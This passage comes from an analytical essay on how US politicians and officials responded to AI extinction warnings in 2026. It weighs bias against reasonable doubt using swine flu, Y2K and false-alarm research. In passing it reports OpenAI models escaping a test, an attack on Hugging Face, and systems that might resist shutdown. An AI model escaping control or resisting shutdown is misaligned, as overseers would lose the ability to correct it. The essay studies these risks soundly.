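Johnson would also have been more convincing if the House had used the time. Solender reports that Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of preparing anything broader on AI.

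Rivalry with China gave both Johnson and Trump another reason to refuse. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that Johnson told CNN "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI. Industry money may also have been a motive. Political groups funded by the industry were spending tens of millions of dollars on the elections, although the Hindustan Times report says they sometimes cancelled each other out.

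### "Hoax"

Trump went further than Johnson and denied the danger itself. On 13 September, at his golf course in Ireland, he told reporters that critics of AI were raising "things that won't happen". That night he said that he was not "downplaying" the risks, but he thought AI would do more good than bad. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social, his social media site, that the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

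The absurdity heuristic could explain Trump's use of the word "hoax", particularly if Yudkowsky is right that people react most strongly to absurd claims when they suspect a trick. But Trump's stated objection was that the executives were behaving strangely, which is about their motives. They may have believed what they said, or they may have asked for rules because the rules might hurt smaller rivals more than their own companies. Trump did not say which part of the argument that AI could cause extinction was wrong, so his posts are poor evidence of how he weighed it.

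His actions were less dismissive than his words. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, and two weeks after the "hoax" post he signed an AI safety agreement with the people he had mocked.

The most senior Democrat on a House committee was almost as sceptical. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who came with "extreme predictions" usually damaged their own credibility. An anonymous politician has little reason to perform for voters, so this is better evidence of sincere disbelief than anything Trump or Johnson said on camera. It fits the absurdity heuristic fairly well, because the member held the extremity of the claim against the person who made it. It also fits ordinary reasoning from base rates, since someone who has sat in Congress for years may have heard many extreme predictions, most of them presumably false.

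The same member supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for personal staff to study the subject when a committee could do it for them. Orpheus had encountered this attitude in 2023, and staff were still short of time, but this time there would be an actual committee to do the work.

### The recess and the accord

The House had four working days left before the elections when Solender's report appeared on 11 September. More than a hundred Democrats signed a letter asking Johnson to cancel the break until Congress passed safeguards. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut" by 16 September. Johnson then cancelled the last day's votes and sent members home early, according to *A High Stakes AI Fight Gets Delayed*, an article on Conservative Free Press, a partisan site that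 approved of his decision.

The electoral calendar clearly influenced this. Members of both parties wanted to campaign, and Congress normally takes a break before an election. The Democrats' letter is weaker evidence of concern than it seems, because they could expect Johnson to refuse and could then blame him. Several Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority.

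On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes its main provisions as voluntary, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump called for "self-policing". The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026) quotes Johnson predicting that people would remember the meeting as one of the most historic ever held. Someone who thought the danger was a hoax could see the accord as an easy way to calm the public, but someone who thought the companies' warnings were sincere would see it as leaving safety to people who had just asked the government for help in slowing down.

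### The midterms and the new majority

In October, several kinds of politicians were campaigning on kill switches. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu called the idea "an easy sell on the campaign trail", although critics considered it political theatre. This conflicts with the simplest electoral explanation, that politicians expect no reward for preventing a disaster. A kill switch is easy to picture and appears to cost voters nothing, so a candidate can take credit for it long before anyone knows whether it works. Pausing AI development would be much harder to sell if people lost jobs or savings as a result.

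The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, a voter who feared extinction would have given the same answer as one who was angry about an electricity bill. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures on AI and data centres, all of which were about restricting data centres.

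Congress took up household electricity costs first. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin considering a bill on building permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. The bill still needed amendments and final passage. Before the election, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) had identified a measure on electricity costs as the only step on AI that Congress could plausibly take in time. Short electoral horizons explain this choice well, since voters see their electricity bills every month.

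Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new members took their seats in January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, on 18 November. On 26 November his bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety.

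Johnson and Jeffries agreed faster after a scandal over Nvidia and suspected Chinese espionage. Within weeks, both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Both already regarded China as a threat, and export controls already existed, so they did not have to accept an unfamiliar idea. On AI safety, some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against the special committee that Lieu wanted, because it would take work away from their own committees. This dispute over power would arise however seriously they took the warnings.

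By 4 December, Congress had passed no law on the dangers that Coxon described, and the Associated Press found no consensus on what such a law should contain. That week, Sanders called for the government to treat AI as a national emergency.

The new majority will face limits that have nothing to do with bias. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto them. With 56 seats, the Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. The Democrats also disagree about whether to rely on standards, licences or lawsuits. Even if most members of Congress believed Coxon, they could therefore fail to pass a law over the objections of a president who did not.

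## Whether dismissing the warnings was reasonable

Officials who did little about AI extinction warnings may have had good reasons, even if they were as prone to bias as anyone else. They could point out that most earlier predictions of doom had failed, and that experts' estimates of this risk differed by factors of thousands. They could add that some of the people giving the warnings ran AI companies, and that nobody had offered a remedy most experts supported.

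### Failed predictions

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, because farmers increased food production faster than the population grew. Ehrlich was a respected scientist, so officials can't avoid acting on false warnings just by ignoring people without scientific standing.

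A record of failed warnings gives officials a low starting probability, which they should then adjust for what is unusual about the current warning. Suppose that one in 1,000 warnings of catastrophe comes true, and that support from leading specialists is 20 times as common among true warnings as among false ones. The odds that a warning with such support is true are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent. Nobody has counted these warnings, however, and an official who thinks such support is only twice as common among true ones would put the probability at about 0.2 per cent.

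The events of 2026 barely affect this argument. The attack on Hugging Face supported the narrower claim that companies can lose control of systems they are testing, but it did not improve the track record of people who predict the end of the world.

### How far experts disagree

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of doom from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though the people listed define doom in different ways.

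Results also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, but people who attend such events are probably more worried than most. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) invited 1,090 people, mostly machine-learning researchers, and 111 replied. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so an official who thinks the danger is exaggerated but worth studying shares that view with some experts.

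Field's survey found that 42 per cent of respondents thought AI that outperforms the best human scientists was too far off to worry about, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn off a system that misbehaved. Rapid progress and the escape of OpenAI's models from a test are now evidence against both views. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. They might worry more if they read it, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read it.

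A 2022 forecasting tournament gave officials better grounds for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, to debate their estimates for months. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.4 per cent among superforecasters, and the debate hardly narrowed the gap. But the superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of progress could still be right about extinction, but their low estimates deserve less deference than they did in 2022.

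*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from a long-running interview podcast and found that guests disagreed about extinction mainly because their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect differed. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. In 2026 the evidence on speed favoured the pessimists, but everyone recovered from the Hugging Face attack, as LeCun would have expected.

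Disagreement among experts should make an official unsure, but it doesn't reduce the probability to zero. If he is 90 per cent confident in LeCun's figure and gives the remaining 10 per cent to the researchers' median, his own estimate should be about 0.5 per cent (0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%). In Jones's economic model, that risk still justified spending 8.3 per cent of national income a year. The disagreement would justify ignoring the warning only if he were almost certain that the sceptics were right.

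### Who gains from the warning

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction helps technology companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that such talk attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates and distracts officials from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions.

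Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues reply that no evidence shows that warnings caused this, since ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the worry. They add that many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics and others with no stake in AI companies. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so he is not a neutral judge either.

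Commercial interests also affect the sceptics. Nick Clegg dismissed many predictions about AI as speculative when he was president of global affairs at Meta, itself an AI company. An official who discounts Sam Altman's view because of his job should discount Clegg's too. Even people with nothing to gain disagree with one another.

Of the reasons for dismissing the warnings, suspected self-interest lost the most force in 2026. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, and the heads of the leading companies asked for slower progress, which was unlikely to attract investors. The companies might still profit from rules that hurt smaller rivals. But a self-interested warning can still be true, so officials who suspected one had reason to look for independent evidence, which they could have funded.

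### No agreed remedy

The 2023 statement called on governments to make reducing the risk of extinction a priority, without proposing how. An official who wanted to act had to choose between a pause, licences, technical standards and a treaty, each of which had expert supporters. He could reasonably have refused to vote for any particular law, but that would not have justified calling the danger imaginary or neglecting cheap steps such as funding research into which measures would work.

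By the end of 2026 members of Congress had written bills for shutdown powers, audits and incident reports, so officials could no longer say that nobody had proposed any measures. The objection that these measures might fail is harder to answer, because nobody has shown that a shutdown order would work on a system capable of resisting it, and an American law would not stop a developer in another country.

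### Whether the people warning are biased

People who warn of extinction may make errors too. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an illness supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it, with familiar symptoms such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A detailed story about an AI takeover could therefore make people overestimate the danger, while a bare statement that AI "could cause extinction" could make them underestimate it.

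A second error is probability neglect, Cass Sunstein's term for ignoring the odds of a frightening outcome. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published an experiment in 2001 in which people said what they would pay to avoid a risk of either losing $20 or getting a painful electric shock.

| Median price to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

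People considered the odds when deciding how much to pay to avoid losing money, but they would pay less than 50% more to avoid an electric shock that was 99 times as likely. A campaigner who says that any chance of extinction is unacceptable encourages this error of giving too little weight to probability.

People also tend to overestimate how likely a whole chain of assumptions is to be true, because each one sounds plausible and people do not multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities for one such chain in a 2021 report on whether AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

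| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
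| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Halving every figure would give 0.08 per cent, so modest doubts about each step can lead to strong doubt about the conclusion. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10 per cent.

AI researchers seem to make this kind of error too. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe in any way was 5 per cent. A separate group estimated the probability of the same catastrophe happening because humans failed to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower event can't be more probable, so at least one of the medians is unreliable, though this comparison doesn't show which.

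The sceptics' arguments also rest on chains of premises. Koçak and colleagues counted an average of 5.85 premises behind pessimistic conclusions about AI and 5.47 behind optimistic ones. If every premise were independent and 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them were true would be 54 per cent for the average pessimistic chain and 56 per cent for the optimistic one. The structure of an argument matters more than this small difference in length. LeCun gives three separate arguments for his conclusion, so it could still hold if one failed, whereas Yampolskiy relies on a single chain.

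### The swine flu campaign of 1976

American officials took a warning seriously in 1976, and the pandemic they feared never came. In January, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one died after a night hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had swine flu, which specialists linked to the pandemic of 1918. The virus had spread from person to person, perhaps infecting as many as 500 recruits, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. But investigators found no human spread beyond the camp.

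*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written for a later health secretary, reconstructs the US government's response to swine flu. When the CDC's advisers met in Atlanta on 10 March 1976, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not share these figures. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and gave the death toll for 1918. On 15 March, with no new evidence, the health secretary, David Mathews, presented a pandemic as certain, telling the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

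When Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, an official told him it was unknown. He took this to mean more than zero and considered that enough. He also thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the odds were only 2 or 5 per cent. Electoral incentives therefore favoured prevention this time, probably because the danger was expected the next winter and officials would have had to explain why they ignored a written warning. Vivid memories also favoured prevention. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard terrible stories about 1918 from his father, a doctor.

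President Gerald Ford's advisers warned him that he would get no credit no matter what happened. On 24 March he asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected to vaccinating the whole country, and nobody spoke. One later regretted staying silent. Ford announced the campaign that afternoon, and Congress provided $135 million.

Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine hurt people. On 11 October three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination, although investigators found no link. In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December. By then it had vaccinated more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, and the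 expected pandemic had not appeared anywhere in the world.

*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* counts 1,098 cases of the syndrome between October and January, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. The fifth of the population that was vaccinated accounted for about half the cases. The extra risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, and *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines* reports that a 2003 scientific review reached a similar figure.

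The outcome does not prove that acting was a mistake. Suppose a pandemic would have been as deadly as the one in 1968, which killed about 34,000 Americans by the usual estimate at the time, and the campaign would have prevented half the deaths. At a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, the campaign would have prevented 340 expected deaths on an eventual budget of about $137 million, or about $400,000 per death prevented. At a 20 per cent chance, the cost would have been about $40,000 per death prevented. The side effect would have offset some of this benefit. It killed about one person for every 2 million vaccinated, so it would have killed roughly 100 if everyone had taken part.

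Sencer still defended the campaign thirty years later. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) write that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They also say that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff brought it up. The memo, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprinted, does not support this account.

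Neustadt and Fineberg objected mainly that Sencer had tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to inject it. Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks, before farmers slaughtered the roosters needed to produce fertilised eggs for the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, had asked what evidence would lead to stockpiling the vaccine instead of injecting it, and got no answer. The CDC's staff had a serious reason for not waiting, since the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country faster than that. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who had most strongly expected a pandemic, later defended immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

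That argument grew weaker as months passed with no sign of the virus. In July Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, though most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week. If Cooper had given a figure in March, such as 10 per cent, he would have had to explain in July why it had not fallen.

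### The Year 2000 problem

Many programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion fixing this, although estimates vary widely. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American system for processing spy-satellite data failed for a time, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated more than 150 pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

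People still disagree about why the Y2K bug caused so few failures. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the problem, credits the repairs. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on them was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and used software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed.

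Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that some organisations spent too much on Y2K, but it does not show that the problem was imaginary. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Officials have no equivalent test for whether AI could cause human extinction, so if they regulated AI strictly and no catastrophe followed, it would be even harder to tell whether the regulation had been necessary.

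### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, officials have a reason to be slow to act on doubtful warnings. Researchers can study this effect in American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

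Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and published the results in 2019. They found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter, and that people overestimated how accurate the warnings were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolinas after two hurricane threats in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on decisions to evacuate.

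The effect therefore seems real in some places but too weak to justify withholding credible warnings. These studies concern ordinary residents facing familiar dangers, and officials may have longer memories. Sencer lost his job in February 1977. A year later, when the government proposed a modest influenza programme for people at high risk, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu".

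### Warnings missing from the lists

Lists of ignored warnings, such as Clarke and Eddy's, have a selection problem because they leave out the warnings that officials were right to ignore. If officials received 1,000 equally credible-looking warnings, of which 10 were true, and dismissed them all, such a list would include only those 10.

| | True warnings ignored | False warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|
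| Officials who can't tell them apart | 9 of 10 | 891 of 990 |
| Officials who judge fairly well | 5 of 10 | 940 of 990 |

The two groups of officials differ in how many false warnings they act on. Those in the first row act on 100 warnings to catch one disaster, while those in the second act on 55 and catch five. An author who looks only at the disasters will miss this difference, find that both groups ignored many true warnings, and may accuse both of bias.

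Covid-19 and climate change are flawed precedents for AI because people chose them after the harm was clear. Sceptics choose warnings where the harm fell short of the prediction, such as swine flu, the Year 2000 problem and Ehrlich's famines. False alarms are also hard to count, because successful prevention can look like one. A fairer study might take every warning that witnesses gave to a legislature in one year and have specialists rate the evidence for each before anyone knew the outcome. Nobody seems to have done this for unprecedented catastrophes.

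### Telling bias from sound doubt

Without such a study, researchers can still look for signs of bias in how a particular official responds. One sign is a response that changes with the messenger or the wording while the evidence stays the same. Researchers could test for this by giving officials identical briefings about AI with different signatures, or by replacing the word "extinction" with "loss of control". But an official who can't check a technical claim should give some weight to the expertise and personal sacrifice of the person making it, though not to their fame or party.

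Congress does poorly by this standard. Coxon added little technical evidence to earlier warnings, yet dozens of members called for urgent action within three days. His sacrifice justified taking him more seriously, and some members had not heard the warning before, but neither fact fully explains why Congress's response changed so suddenly.

Another sign of bias is a response that stays the same when the evidence changes. Outsiders can easily misjudge this, because a reasonable change of mind can be small. If an incident is twice as likely in a world where AI is very dangerous as in one where it isn't, an official who began at 1 per cent should move to about 2 per cent, and nobody may notice. A view that stays fixed through years of rapid progress is more suspicious. Ted Lieu responded well, becoming more alarmed as the technology advanced. Cooper responded badly in July 1976, although his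 error was too much alarm rather than too little. People who are 99 per cent sure of doom should also be asked whether their view changes with the evidence.

The most practical test is Alexander's question of what evidence would change the official's mind. A useful answer is something observable before the catastrophe, such as independent testers finding that a system resists being shut down. Lieu gave a partial answer in 2024 when he asked what specific harm a law would prevent. Donald Trump named no such evidence when he called the danger a "hoax". The British parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop a dangerous project unintentionally gave a better answer than Trump, because his claim would be disproved if a board knew of an unacceptable risk and let the work continue. Mike Johnson did not say what evidence would persuade him to support an emergency law. His silence is only weak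 evidence of bias, since politicians have reason to avoid naming conditions that opponents could hold them to.
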